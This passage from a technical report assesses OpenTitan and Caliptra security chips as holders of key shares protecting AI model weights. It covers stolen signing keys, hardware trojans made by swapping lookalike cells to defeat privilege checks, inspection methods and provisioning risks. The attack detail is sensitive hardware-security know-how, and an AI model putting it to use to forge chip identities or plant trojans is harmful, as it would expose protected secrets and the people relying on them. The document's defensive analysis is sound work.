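An Owner who commissions its own variant can remove the second dependency. The chip has four slots for each type of boot key, one for testing and returned chips and three for production firmware. If the factory fills the production slots with the Owner's keys, the Owner signs ROM_EXT. *Device Provisioning* describes an older arrangement in which the keys were in the ROM, so changing them would have required new masks.

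### If someone steals the Creator's keys

Suppose a developer uses 20 Earl Grey chips as share holders, and a thief steals the key with which the Creator signs chip certificates.

If the developer relies only on the Creator's certificates, the thief can generate an identity key on a laptop and sign a certificate for it that lists the correct hashes of the ROM and ROM_EXT. The thief then uses that key to certify a second one and asks the dealer for a share. Every signature is valid, so the dealer encrypts the share to the laptop. Under a 2-of-3 threshold, the thief then needs only one more share.

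The thief can copy a genuine device identifier, so checking the identifier would not stop them. Comparing the identity key with the registry would expose the laptop, unless the thief could also add entries to the registry. The problem would not go away with time, because Creator certificates have no expiry date and remain valid until the Creator revokes them.

Now suppose that before the theft the developer had checked all 20 chips and used its own certificate authority to sign each one's Owner Identity, the current Owner's attestation key. The dealer accepts only certificates from that authority, so it rejects the laptop. But if the developer adds a twenty-first chip after the theft, the Creator's signature no longer proves that the chip is genuine. The developer would need other evidence, such as a registry entry that predates the theft.

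When the Creator discovers the theft, it may revoke every certificate signed with the stolen key, including those of the developer's 20 genuine chips. OpenTitan expects Owners to keep a list that matches each Creator Identity to an Owner Identity, so they can tell which chips a revocation affects. If the chips generated their own secrets, the stolen key doesn't reveal those secrets, and the developer can reasonably keep the chips in service.

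Even if the thief also took over an appliance that injected the secrets, the chips' current Owner Identities are safe because they depend on the random Owner seed. But the developer has to be more careful when it changes the binding label of its bootloader. ROM_EXT then generates a new seed and a new Owner Identity, and the chip certifies the new key with its Creator Identity. A thief with a copy of the Creator Identity could certify a key on a laptop instead, and the developer might sign it. The developer can avoid this by connecting to the chip directly, in a building it controls, before signing the new key.

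The developer's certificates give no protection if the thief steals the keys that sign ROM_EXT, because a program forged with those keys would run on a genuine chip that the developer has already approved. The thief also needs a way to install the program, which a dishonest data center operator would have. The Creator can revoke the stolen key's slot, but with three production slots and no way to refill them, it can replace the key only twice. Each chip records the revocation in its own memory, so an operator who blocks the update can keep a chip accepting the stolen key.

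### Darjeeling, a second route to production

Darjeeling is a version of OpenTitan for use in a larger chip. lowRISC (2023) announced its early release in November 2023, with contributions from Google, Winbond, Rivos, Giesecke+Devrient and zeroRISC. Rivos, which develops RISC-V server processors, then adapted OpenTitan for its own silicon. Rivos founder Mark Hayter told The Stack that in a product made of several chiplets (separate dies in one package), each chiplet has its own OpenTitan block, and the blocks can vouch for one another.

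OpenTitan's project history records Rivos's announcement in October 2025 that it had provisioned a root of trust based on Darjeeling. According to the title of Rivos's post, in OpenTitan's list of news articles, this happened during production of the processor and in collaboration with others. Neither entry covers who the collaborators were, who signed the certificates, or whether the chips generated their own secrets. The announcement is still evidence that a second company has taken the design through provisioning in a factory, but it does not establish that anyone can buy the processor.

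Integrating OpenTitan into a processor changes which parties the holder of a key share depends on. Earl Grey, the standalone chip, can come from a different foundry and manufacturer than the server's processor. Darjeeling is a block on the same silicon as the processor it serves, so the company that builds the processor chooses one foundry for both and would normally provision both.

Under a 2-of-3 threshold, a developer might put one share on Nuvoton's Earl Grey chip, one in the Darjeeling block of a Rivos processor and one in an enclave on that same processor. Rivos or its foundry could then obtain the second and third shares, which are enough to recover the model key. If the developer moves the third share to a third manufacturer's processor, no single manufacturer's hardware holds two shares. But an error in the circuitry that Earl Grey and Darjeeling have in common could still expose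 two shares.

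## Checking a finished chip against its published design

Anyone can download OpenTitan's RTL, but a developer who puts a key share on an OpenTitan chip receives the chip in a sealed package. If someone changed the circuit between the source code and the silicon, the chip could pass its tests, hold a valid certificate and still leak the share. Engineers call such a deliberate, hidden change a hardware trojan.

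### Where a chip can depart from its RTL

Some differences between a chip and its published design are legal and expected. The Apache 2.0 license lets companies modify the design and keep their additions private, according to OpenTitan's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The netlist also contains secret constants, such as Earl Grey's hardware secret, so if the manufacturer picks its own values, nobody outside can reproduce the production netlist exactly. Other differences can enter at any later step.

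| Step | What could go wrong | OpenTitan | Caliptra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesis | A faulty or subverted tool changes the logic | Production netlist not public | Each integrator has its own netlist |
| Cells, memories, analog blocks | A block does more than its description | Flash, one-time-programmable memory, noise source and sensors closed | Integrator supplies memories, fuses and noise source |
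| Layout | Someone swaps or adds gates in the file | Not public | Part of the integrator's confidential layout |
| Masks and fabrication | The foundry alters shapes or materials | Process confidential | Process confidential |
| Packaging | A different die goes into the package | Records not public | Records not public |

OpenTitan's closed blocks handle some of its most sensitive data. According to the *Flash Controller HWIP Technical Specification*, a public controller sits in front of a closed wrapper and a closed flash module that stores the Creator and Owner seeds. The one-time-programmable memory has the same structure. The *OTP Controller Technical Specification* provides a generic model so that developers can simulate the chip without the proprietary block, but tests that use the model cannot find a flaw in the real block. The open controllers somewhat limit the damage such a flaw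 could do, because they can scramble data before it reaches either memory.

The noise source has no comparable protection. It is part of the Analog Sensor Top, a block that also supplies the clocks, internal power and tamper sensors. Nuvoton controls most of the block's countermeasures, according to OpenTitan's *Analog Sensor Top Technical Specification*. Tests might not reveal a predictable noise source, because a cipher's output passes statistical tests even though anyone with the key can predict it.

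The *Caliptra* specification from CHIPS Alliance, the open-hardware group that hosts the project's code, calls for integrators to use the RTL and firmware unmodified. But it does not cover the later steps of chip production. The CHIPS Alliance integration guide also requires integrators to replace some files with components from their foundry's cell library. A CHIPS Alliance (2025) presentation places the memories, fuses and noise source in a wrapper outside the Caliptra core.

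Chips with fewer closed parts exist, but they lack things a key-share holder needs. VE-HEP, a project that used open tools and components from source code to silicon, omitted a hardware random number generator because no open one was available (Nicosia, 2026, *Reproducible Design and Verification Workflow for TRNG Integration in a RISC-V SoC*). When the hardware engineer Andrew Huang described the open manufacturing kits from Google and eFabless on his blog, Bunnie Studios, they disclosed even the transistors but covered only older processes of 90 to 180 nanometers.

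### Comparing the design files

A manufacturer can prove that its netlist computes the same functions as the RTL. Suppose the RTL allows a memory access if a program is in the most privileged mode (m) or the address is in a permitted region (r). Synthesis might build "m OR r" from a NOR gate followed by an inverter. An equivalence checker feeds the outputs of the two versions into an XOR gate, which outputs 1 only when they differ, and then proves that no values of m and r produce a 1. If someone had replaced the inverter with a buffer, which passes its input unchanged, the outputs would differ for all four combinations of m and r.

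For a whole chip, an equivalence checker usually pairs the registers in the RTL with those in the netlist and compares the logic between them. This comparison covers every possible input, which simulation cannot do. But the checker relies on the library's description of each cell and cannot check the inside of a closed block. It also needs the production netlist, so an outside buyer can run it only with the manufacturer's cooperation.

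Another tool then extracts the gates and wires from the layout and checks them against the netlist. Both checks compare files, so they cannot detect a change made after the layout leaves the design house. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) describes how little access such a change requires. An outsider could intercept the layout file or break into the foundry's storage, or a single foundry employee could swap a few standard cells, the ready-made gate layouts in the foundry's library. The normal production process would then print the altered circuit.

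### Looking inside the chip

An inspector has to compare the silicon with the layout to find such a change. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* describes a 2023 test by Endres Puschner and colleagues of how well this works on chips from four manufacturing processes. They removed material chemically and mechanically, took several thousand electron-microscope images of the lowest layers, and had software compare each cell with the design file. Because the chips had already been made, one team member made 40 changes to the design files instead, without telling the others what or where they were.

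The researchers found 37 of the 40 changes, and the three they missed were all on the 28-nanometer chip. They also wrongly flagged about 500 of more than 1.5 million cells, or roughly one in 3,000, which is few enough for a person to check by hand.

Dorschel and colleagues reanalyzed the same images by comparing the positions of vias, the small metal contacts that appear as bright dots. Their software averages 50 examples of each cell type, then flags any cell that fits another type better than the type specified in the layout. The table compares the two methods on the 24 changes that replaced one standard cell with another, six per chip.

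| Process | Found by Puschner's team | False alarms | Found by Dorschel and colleagues | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | More than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

The newer method found everything, but at 65 nanometers it mistook bright imaging flaws for vias. The two methods fail for different reasons, so an inspector would do best to use both. Even for the 28-nanometer chip, the analysis took only about a day on a laptop and two to four hours of a person's time. Preparing and imaging the chip is more expensive and destroys it.

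An inspection like this would need Earl Grey's production layout, and the inspector would have to know that the layout matches the published design. If the manufacturer had added the trojan to the layout before handing it over, the images of the chip would still match. A convincing inspection therefore checks the netlist against the public RTL, the layout against the netlist, and the silicon against the layout.

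### Changes that are hard to see

The people who made the changes in the 2023 experiment did not try to choose cells that look alike. Dorschel and colleagues searched the four cell libraries for pairs with different functions but identical via patterns. They found five at 28 nanometers, one each at 40 and 90, and none at 65, although one pair there came close. Most pairs had opposite functions, such as an inverter and a buffer, or XOR and XNOR. Better microscopes would remove noise but could not distinguish cells whose vias are in the same places.

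To show what an attacker could do with these pairs, the team laid out Ibex, the processor core that OpenTitan uses, in two manufacturing processes. Swapping three cells in the 65-nanometer version, or two in the 28-nanometer version, made the privilege check always succeed, so any program could read memory reserved for the most privileged code. The swaps didn't require moving any wires. The team tested the attack on layouts and never manufactured the altered chips.

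On a share holder, a flaw like this could let an ordinary program read the share while the release program has it in memory. Earl Grey would be somewhat harder to attack, because its two Ibex cores run in lockstep and an attacker would presumably have to alter both. A simple test that attempts a forbidden access would reveal the trojan. An attacker could evade that test by making the trojan activate only on a secret trigger, but that would take many more cells.

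Designers can close this gap with little effect on the chip's size or timing. When Dorschel and colleagues barred the nine cell types in the five identical 28-nanometer pairs, the design grew by 0.013% and its timing worsened by 0.047%. An attacker can still use the barred cells, but the design no longer contains lookalikes for them to replace. A buyer who commissions its own OpenTitan variant could require this restriction. Caliptra's hosts include server processors built on much finer processes, where Dorschel and colleagues expect more lookalikes, though they did not test any of those processes.

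A foundry can also leave every shape unchanged and alter the doping, the impurities that determine how a region of silicon conducts. This can leave a transistor permanently on or off. Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues described trojans of this kind in 2013, and other researchers showed in 2014 that special electron-microscope techniques can reveal them. Dorschel and colleagues expect inspecting a whole die this way to be costly and difficult.

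Electrical tests are cheaper and leave the chip intact, but they miss small changes. Measurements of power consumption or other emissions typically detect a trojan only if it is at least a ten-thousandth to a thousandth the size of the design, according to *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015). That is 100 to 1,000 gates in a one-million-gate chip, far more than the two or three in the Ibex attack. The same paper describes a weakness in built-in self-test, in which a chip compresses its test results into a short signature. Different results can give the same signature, so an attacker can design a trojan that still produces the expected one.

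Infrared imaging could be used to check every chip. Silicon is transparent to near-infrared light, so a camera can photograph the circuits through the back of a die if the package leaves it exposed. But light with a wavelength of about 1,000 nanometers cannot resolve details much smaller than 500 nanometers. An inspector could recognize the large blocks and notice a missing or extra one, but could not tell an inverter from a buffer. X-ray imaging can resolve much finer details without destroying the chip, but so far it has required a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator.

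### How many chips to destroy

Since detailed inspection destroys a chip, a buyer can inspect only a sample. If the attacker changed a mask, every chip made from it has the trojan, so inspecting one is enough, provided the method can detect the change. Sampling is much weaker if someone mixed a few altered chips into a delivery, for example at the packaging house.

Suppose 1% of the chips in a large delivery are altered. The chance that 100 randomly chosen chips are all unaltered is 0.99^100, or about 37%. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one altered chip, the buyer would have to destroy 299. If only one chip in 1,000 were altered, that number would rise to 2,995.

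These figures assume that inspection always detects an altered chip. If it detects only half of them, in line with the older method, which caught three out of six at 28 nanometers, the chance that 100 inspections find nothing rises to 0.995^100, or 61%. That chance is 100% if the microscope cannot see the change.

A developer who needs 20 share holders might buy 120 chips and inspect 100 chosen at random, which destroys them. If exactly one chip is altered, the chance that it is among the 20 put into service is 20 in 120, or 17%. These odds don't apply if an attacker can replace a chip after the inspection.

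### Records from the factory and the cloud companies

Checking fabrication records could in principle cover every chip without damaging any. *Chip Traceability Viewpoint* (Andersen, Eilertson and colleagues, 2026) reports that at a NIST workshop on January 27, 2026, IBM's Effendi Leobandung presented a way to detect tampering from data collected during fabrication. The foundry produces this data, so the method should work better against one dishonest employee than against a dishonest foundry.

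In the same session, Google's Jeff Andersen and Microsoft's Eric Eilertson described the problem of authenticating incoming chips. Customers depend on cloud hardware to keep their data confidential and intact, so the cloud company has to verify that the hardware is authentic, and it "can't do it alone". Checking a chip's certificate is not enough, because a chip with a trojan from the foundry would still receive a genuine certificate.

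*Semiconductor Supply Chain & Traceability Effort at NIST* (Lightman, Amberiadis and Rekhi, 2026) reports that the companies at the workshop were willing to agree on shared standards but reluctant to reveal proprietary data. Few wanted to replace their own tracking systems with a universal one, and nobody had settled who would pay. Cloud and chip companies gave themselves six months to agree on a minimum set of data for each chip. As of May 2026, NIST expected to start on a prototype within a couple of months and to hold a workshop on its progress in spring 2027. A developer choosing key-share holders in late 2026 therefore cannot count on an industry-wide record of where a chip has been.

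### What openness gives the developer

The main benefit of a public design is that outsiders can look for mistakes in it. If they find and fix a bug in the RTL, chips later built from the corrected version will not have it. Buyers of a proprietary enclave depend on the vendor and its chosen auditors to find and fix mistakes.

Except for the closed blocks, a laboratory that obtains the netlist and layout under a confidentiality agreement can also check them against the published RTL, which the manufacturer does not control.

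The license also allows a second company to make the same design at another foundry. A developer could then put one share on a chip from each foundry, so a trojan inserted at either foundry would expose only one share. A second source for Earl Grey is still only a possibility, since lowRISC lists only Nuvoton's version.

None of this proves that a particular chip is free of trojans. A developer should therefore assume that any chip may contain one and avoid giving chips from the same foundry enough shares to recover the model key.

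## How Caliptra works inside a vendor's processor

Caliptra is a block of circuitry, with its own small processor and firmware, that chip companies build into larger products such as CPUs, GPUs and storage controllers. It is not sold as a separate chip. Microsoft, Google and AMD announced the project in 2022, and NVIDIA joined soon afterwards, according to the newsletter SemiAnalysis. CHIPS Alliance (2022), which took in the project in December 2022, counts all four as founders. The license is free and anyone can contribute, but a committee of the four founders decides major technical questions by a three-quarters vote, according to CHIPS Alliance.

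Putting the root of trust inside the processor makes it harder to bypass. If it is a separate chip, an attacker with physical access to the motherboard can get around it by attaching an interposer, a small circuit that changes the data on the wires between two chips. A block inside the processor has no such exposed wires. It is also small, at about a quarter of a square millimeter according to the Open Compute Project (2025), a group that shares data-center hardware designs and publishes the Caliptra specification. At 400 MHz, it boots and produces its certificates in under 200 milliseconds.

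### From the fuses to a signed measurement

To protect Caliptra's most valuable secrets, the CHIPS Alliance specification assumes that an attacker controls all the changeable software on the chip, including Caliptra's own firmware. Caliptra therefore stores these secrets in a key vault that firmware cannot read. Firmware can still have the cryptographic engines use a key by specifying its slot.

At a cold boot, Caliptra derives its identities as follows:

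1. The chip's fuses hold an encrypted seed. The hardware decrypts it with a key built into the circuit to obtain the unique device secret.
2. The ROM has the hardware derive the IDevID key pair, the chip's permanent identity. The hardware then erases the device secret.
3. The ROM derives a second identity, LDevID. It also depends on up to 32 bytes of random data that the chip's owner can burn into the fuses.
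4. The ROM checks the firmware's signatures and hashes its first program, the first mutable code (FMC). It derives the AliasFMC key from this hash, the owner's public key and the chip's security state, which includes whether the debug port is open.
5. The FMC hashes the main firmware, known as the runtime, and derives the AliasRT key.
6. The runtime certifies further keys for other code on the chip and signs measurements on request.

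In the notation used above for DICE, and in simplified form, steps 3 to 5 are:

```
secret 0 = KDF(device secret, owner's random data)
secret 1 = KDF(secret 0, H(FMC), security state, owner key)
secret 2 = KDF(secret 1, H(runtime))
```

No stage can access the secret of the stage before it. An attacker who takes over the runtime could make the hardware sign false statements with the AliasRT key, but could not copy that key or use the keys from earlier stages.

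Opening the debug port does not expose the secrets either. When someone unlocks debugging on a chip already in service, the hardware clears the key vault and replaces the device secret with a well-known debug value, so the chip can no longer use its normal identities. It needs a cold boot to return to the locked state.

The resulting chain has five certificates below the vendor's own:

| Certificate | Key that signs it | What it identifies |
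|---|---|---|
| IDevID | The vendor's factory authority | The chip |
| LDevID | IDevID | The chip with its owner's random data |
| AliasFMC | LDevID | The first program, the security state, and the vendor's and owner's firmware keys |
| AliasRT | AliasFMC | The runtime and its security version |
| DPE (DICE Protection Environment) | AliasRT | A key that Caliptra uses on behalf of other code |

The specification calls for two signatures at each step, one with ECDSA on the P-384 curve and one with the post-quantum scheme ML-DSA-87. An ECDSA signature is 96 bytes and an ML-DSA-87 signature is 4,627. Five certificates therefore carry 480 bytes of ECDSA signatures and 23,135 bytes of ML-DSA-87 signatures. The rest of the chip exchanges data with Caliptra through a mailbox, which version 2.1 reduces to 16 KiB in one of its two modes. A full post-quantum chain would have to pass through that smaller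 mailbox in pieces.

### The passive core and the subsystem

In versions 1.x, Caliptra works beside the vendor's boot controller, which remains in charge of starting the chip. The specification calls this passive mode. The vendor's boot code hashes each program before running it and sends the hash to Caliptra, which stores it. Caliptra's ROM can accept eight hashes before its firmware starts. If the vendor's code needs to record more than eight before then, it has to disable attestation until the next cold reset.

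This arrangement depends on the vendor's boot code reporting firmware hashes accurately. An attacker who exploits a flaw in that code could load altered firmware and send Caliptra the hash of an approved version. Caliptra would sign the hash, and a remote share holder that relies on the signature would release its key share to the altered firmware. The specification lists manipulated measurements from the host chip as a threat but leaves the countermeasure blank.

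Version 2.0 introduced the subsystem, which puts Caliptra in charge of more of the boot process. It adds a second microcontroller, the Manufacturer Control Unit (MCU), for the integrator's firmware, as well as controllers for the fuses and the chip's life cycle. It also adds streaming boot, in which another component, typically the server's management controller, sends the firmware when the chip starts:

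1. Caliptra's ROM receives, checks and starts Caliptra's firmware.
2. Caliptra receives and checks a manifest for the chip's other firmware.
3. Caliptra checks the MCU's firmware and only then lets the MCU run it.
4. The MCU fetches the remaining firmware and has Caliptra authorize each piece.

Caliptra receives and measures the MCU's main firmware itself, so an attacker can no longer substitute that firmware and report a false hash. However, the MCU's ROM runs before this check and has to report any sensitive settings it loads. Integrators can still choose passive mode in versions 2.x, so a buyer needs to know a chip's mode as well as its version.

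*Azure Secure Hardware Architecture* (Kelly, Microsoft, 2025) puts the complete subsystem at 1,640,145 logic gates. Adams Bridge, the post-quantum accelerator, uses 521,368 of them (32%). The MCU, the fuse and life-cycle controllers and the other parts specific to the subsystem use about 279,000 (17%). Version 2 therefore added nearly half of the logic that a reviewer has to check, and reviews of version 1 did not cover it.

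The table combines CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra releases* with the dates of the specifications and announcements.

| Release | Main additions | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Identity, measurement and attestation | Specification published March 2024 |
| 1.1 | Faster elliptic-curve and hash-based signatures | Released |
| 1.2 | Authorization of other firmware against a manifest | Released |
| 2.0 | Subsystem, ML-DSA signatures on firmware, cryptographic services for other code | Specification published July 2025 |
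| 2.1 | ML-KEM, and management of storage keys (L.O.C.K.) | RTL released October 2025 |
| 2.2 | Streaming boot over USB, wider testing | Not on the May 2026 release list |

CHIPS Alliance (2026) announced talks on version 2.2 for a conference from October 12 to 15, 2026, but gave no release date for the version. Firmware 1.2 also runs on version 1.0 hardware, so an update can give chips already in use some new features, but not Adams Bridge, which is part of the circuit. Integrators of version 2.0 need RTL 2.0.2 or later, because earlier RTL is incompatible with the ROM.

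### What Caliptra could do with a key share

A share holder has to check the requester's attestation and apply a release rule. Caliptra's core has most of the cryptography for this but no program that does it. It can verify a signature over a hash, sign measurements and, since version 2.0, perform other cryptographic operations for code elsewhere on the chip. The project expects integrators to use its firmware unmodified, so a developer cannot simply add a release program to the core. Kelly told SemiAnalysis that the founders wanted to keep unrelated features out because extra code weakens security.

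The core also lacks a full certificate parser. It produces its own certificates by filling in fixed-length templates, so it avoids the complexity of a parser. This simplicity makes Caliptra easier to review, but it also makes the core unsuitable as a share holder, which would need a full parser to check the certificates of an AMD or Intel processor.

The MCU is a more realistic place for a release program. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Manufacturer Control Unit (MCU) Firmware and SDK* describes a development kit in the Rust programming language that chip makers can build on. Suppose a chip maker adds a release program to its MCU firmware and stores the encrypted share in flash outside the chip. A release could then work like this:

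1. The MCU receives the requester's attestation report and reads its certificates.
2. Caliptra checks the signatures, and the MCU compares the report with the release rule.
3. If the report satisfies the rule, Caliptra decrypts the share.
4. The chip encrypts the share to the requester's public key and sends it.

With version 2.1 hardware, the last step could use ML-KEM if the firmware supports it for this purpose. That would protect the share against later decryption by a quantum computer, a protection the first generation of Earl Grey cannot provide.

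The release count is one of two weak points in this design that Earl Grey avoids. Caliptra keeps its lasting state in fuses, and each fuse bit can change only once. At one bit per release, an allowance of 50 releases would use up 50 bits, and the next allowance would use up 50 more. If the count were in ordinary flash, the operator could reset it by restoring an old copy. The chip maker would therefore have to add rewritable memory that the operator cannot roll back.

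If Caliptra returns the decrypted share to the MCU, the share sits in the MCU's own memory, where a firmware bug could leak it even though the keys in Caliptra's vault remain safe. On Earl Grey the share also passes through ordinary memory, but the Owner can write and sign the program that handles it. On a Caliptra chip, the chip maker provides the MCU firmware, so a developer needs the chip maker to add the program that releases the share.

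The standard firmware is listed as handling recovery, root-of-trust services and platform integration. A service that releases key shares to remote machines would be a new feature. A related project, which Marvell and Altera engineers planned to present at the October conference, would let Caliptra distribute encryption keys, but only to other hardware blocks on the same chip, so it would not provide a way to check a remote requester.

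Caliptra is better suited to the processor that requests the model key shares than to a device that holds one. A holder on an Earl Grey chip could require a Caliptra-signed report from that processor and refuse to release its share if the debug port is open or the firmware is out of date. This makes the requester easier to check but doesn't add another share holder.

### Reviews, fixes and certification

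Caliptra's main early review took place before version 1.0. Microsoft hired the security company NCC Group to assess version 0.9 in August and September 2023, according to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2023). The assessment followed the Open Compute Project's Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement (S.A.F.E.) program, which sets requirements for such audits. The 71-page report has about 15 pages of detailed findings on the ROM and about two on libcaliptra, the library that other software uses to send Caliptra commands.

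The report came early enough that the project could still correct the ROM before version 1.0. But it predates the subsystem, the MCU and Adams Bridge, so it is poor evidence about a version 2 chip.

Microsoft's *Caliptra 2.1* (2025) describes further checks on later releases. Reviewers under the S.A.F.E. program examine the design, and outside companies use formal verification, which proves that a circuit has a stated property for every possible input. The project publishes its tests and coverage reports. For version 2.2, lowRISC, which maintains OpenTitan, has worked with Google and Microsoft to extend the tests to more blocks, including VeeR, the open processor core that Caliptra uses. Bugs in VeeR could affect Caliptra. Because of this collaboration, some of the same people look for mistakes in both OpenTitan and Caliptra, and they could overlook the same kind of mistake in each.

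CHIPS Alliance raises a firmware's security version number when a security-critical fix requires it. As of May 2026, its list showed this number as zero for the firmware of every release. This suggests the project had not yet needed to block old firmware, but it is little evidence about flaws in the ROM or RTL, which a firmware update cannot remove. Caspia Technologies (2026), which sells software for finding security flaws in chip designs, mentioned results from its own analysis of Caliptra in a press release promoting its products, so the details would need an independent check.

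All of these reviews concern the published design. The specification covers power analysis and fault injection, but it strongly recommends countermeasures without requiring them, and it excludes attacks that open the chip's package. Each integrator produces its own physical layout, which affects how much a chip's power consumption reveals, so a good laboratory result for one company's chip does not carry over to another's. Fraunhofer AISEC opened Earl Grey's package and tested the silicon. A buyer of a Caliptra chip would need a similar test of that exact product.

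Caliptra's specification also makes the chip maker responsible for certification under FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules. CHIPS Alliance's 2025 presentation describes Caliptra as capable of Level 1, the lowest of the standard's four levels. The extensions for storage keys complicate certification, and Samsung engineers planned to explain at the October conference how validating the extensions differs from validating the rest of Caliptra.

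### Which chips contain Caliptra

Claims about Caliptra's adoption go further than the public evidence for particular products. Microsoft wrote of "broad adoption" in October 2025, and Mains (2026), in *CHIPS Alliance 2025*, described widespread use in cloud processors, memory and storage, but neither named a chip. The table shows that evidence as of early October 2026.

| Product | Evidence | Caliptra version |
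|---|---|---|
| Axiado TCU, a server security and management chip | Maker's statement | 1.0, as an option |
| ScaleFlux FC5116, a controller for solid-state drives | Maker's announcement; shipping unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| ASPEED AST2700, a server management controller | Press report and boot code | Unconfirmed |
| AMD server processors | Commitment, no model named | Unconfirmed |
| Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips | Commitments, no models named | Unconfirmed |
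| NVIDIA chips | Founding member, no model confirmed | Unconfirmed |

Axiado gives the clearest confirmation, and its chip also shows how limited the role of Caliptra 1.0 is. Caliptra provides measurement and identity, while a separate block called the Secure Vault handles secure boot, updates and recovery. Axiado's claim of FIPS 140-3 Level 2 certification refers to the Secure Vault, which would be the more natural place for a key share on this chip.

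ScaleFlux called the FC5116 the first drive controller to integrate Caliptra in an announcement reproduced by TechPowerUp. The company expected to send out samples soon and said customers could begin production in 2025.

ServeTheHome lists Caliptra among the AST2700's new features. The QEMU emulator's boot code for the chip supports this, since it reads Caliptra manifests and follows a reference implementation in ASPEED's repository.

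These three products manage servers or storage, and none of them runs a large model. Because they are separate chips, they could hold a key share outside the main processor if their makers added a release program.

The evidence for main processors is weaker. SemiAnalysis reported that Google and Microsoft were aiming to have Caliptra in their own silicon in 2024, with AMD following soon after. The Open Compute Project's specification records commitments from all three, but these do not identify the first product to contain Caliptra. Google also confirmed that it was integrating the block into its own designs and working with suppliers, according to Dark Reading's *Chip Giants Finalize Spec to Bake Security Into Silicon*.

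AMD's Venice server processor could plausibly use Caliptra. StorageReview's *AMD 6th Gen EPYC Venice* lists an enhanced root of trust with post-quantum algorithms and FIPS 140-3 Level 1 certification. Caliptra would fit that description, but so would a proprietary design, and Caliptra does not appear in the feature list.

NVIDIA's network chips pose the same problem. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes DICE certificates on the ConnectX-9 that come from a "hardware root of trust". These certificates do not establish that the chip contains Caliptra, because DICE is a public method that many designs use. Before relying on Caliptra in any of these processors, a developer would need the maker to confirm the RTL version, the mode and the results of tests on the finished chip.

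## Whether Caliptra adds a trust anchor independent of the vendor

If a program on an AMD processor or NVIDIA GPU stores a key share under keys that Caliptra guards, the share does not survive a complete compromise of the chip maker. Caliptra's source code comes from a consortium, but the chip maker builds the block into its own silicon and usually installs the block's secrets and signs its firmware. The share can survive a narrower compromise, such as the theft of a single signing key, if the chip's owner has used the controls that Caliptra offers.

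### Who controls each step

The CHIPS Alliance specification leaves foundry integration, physical countermeasures, analog parts and testing after manufacture to the chip maker. It also excludes the security of the factory's operations, even though the chip gets its identity there.

| Step | Who normally controls it | What that party could do |
|---|---|---|
| Layout, fuses, noise source | Chip maker and foundry | Alter the circuit or make secrets predictable |
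| Obfuscation key | Chip maker and foundry | Decrypt a chip's seed after reading its fuses |
| Device secret | Whoever runs the factory's test equipment | Keep a copy, or give several chips the same secret |
| IDevID certificate | Chip maker, or the owner in some arrangements | Certify a key that was never in a chip |
| Firmware signature | Chip maker, with the owner as co-signer | Approve firmware that reads the share |
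| Debug unlock | Chip maker | Open the debug port of a chip in service |

Caliptra's hardware uses a built-in obfuscation key to decrypt the seed of the device secret. This encryption protects the seed from a thief who can read the fuses but does not know the key. It gives little protection against the chip maker, because the key is part of the circuit and is the same for a whole class of chips.

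In subsystem mode, Caliptra can generate the seed from its own noise source, so the chip maker doesn't need to handle it. But Caliptra's ROM sends the seed to an address that the chip maker sets when integrating the block, so a dishonest chip maker could design the chip to let test equipment read a copy there.

The certificate request is another weak point in chips with Caliptra 1.0, including Axiado's. Someone between the chip and the factory's signing device could replace the chip's request with their own and receive a genuine certificate for a key stored on a laptop. Version 2.0 protects the request against alteration.

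The fuses hold up to eight hashes of public keys whose owners can unlock a production chip for debugging. Caliptra then clears its own secrets, but this does not cover a decrypted share in the memory of the MCU, the microcontroller that runs the chip maker's firmware. The chip maker's design determines what happens to that share.

### Three ways to provision a chip

*Provisioning Flows for Caliptra Subsystem*, a 2025 presentation by Trippel, Munjal and other engineers at Google and Microsoft, describes three arrangements. In the table, cloning means copying a real chip's device secret, and faking means getting a valid certificate for a key that was never in a chip.

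| Arrangement | Installs the device secret | Signs the IDevID certificate | Could clone a chip | Could fake a chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner makes its own chips | Owner | Owner | Owner | Owner |
| Chip maker builds for one owner | Chip maker | Owner, on delivery | Chip maker | Owner, or the chip maker if the owner signs requests unchecked |
| Chip maker builds for the open market | Chip maker | Chip maker | Chip maker | Chip maker |

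A cloud company that makes its own chips runs the test equipment and the certificate authority itself, so no outside chip maker can copy its secrets. This protects the company but is bad for a model developer who rents its machines. The developer splits the key partly to keep the weights from the cloud company, but the company can endorse a fake share holder.

When a chip maker builds for one owner, it installs the secrets and sends the chips' certificate requests to the owner. The chips ship without a certificate, and the owner signs one for each chip on delivery. A thief who steals the chip maker's certificate key gains nothing, because the owner does not rely on it. The chip maker could add requests for keys that it generated on a server, but the owner can catch this by making each delivered chip sign a random number. This test does not detect a clone, because the clone has the same key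 as the original chip.

Most model developers would presumably buy AMD or NVIDIA processors on the open market. These chips arrive with the chip maker's certificate, leaving the owner to add only random data. Anyone who steals the chip maker's certificate key can create any number of fake chips. The IDevID certificate cannot be renewed and expires in the year 9999, so the buyer depends on the chip maker for any revocation.

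### Adding the owner's secret and signature

An owner worried that someone copied the device secret at the factory can burn its own random data into the fuses when the chip arrives. At the next reset, the chip derives a new LDevID, which a thief cannot compute from the device secret alone.

CHIPS Alliance says this defense fails if the thief can fully impersonate the chip while the owner is enrolling it, or can read the new fuse contents later, for example when the chip goes back for repair. The owner also shouldn't accept the new LDevID only because the IDevID key signed it, since a thief with the device secret could produce the same signature. Connecting to the chip directly gives better evidence, as it does with OpenTitan. After accepting the new LDevID, the owner should reject any other LDevID signed by the chip's IDevID key.

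The owner can also co-sign Caliptra's firmware. If the fuses contain a hash of the owner's public key, Caliptra will not start firmware that lacks the owner's signature, so a thief with the chip maker's signing key would also need the owner's key to run altered firmware.

If the fuses do not contain that hash, Caliptra takes the owner's key from the firmware image, and the thief can supply a new key. The chip then starts, but its AliasFMC certificate lists the unfamiliar key, so a remote verifier can reject the chip. The keys derived from that stage onward also change, so the thief's firmware cannot decrypt a share stored under one of the original keys.

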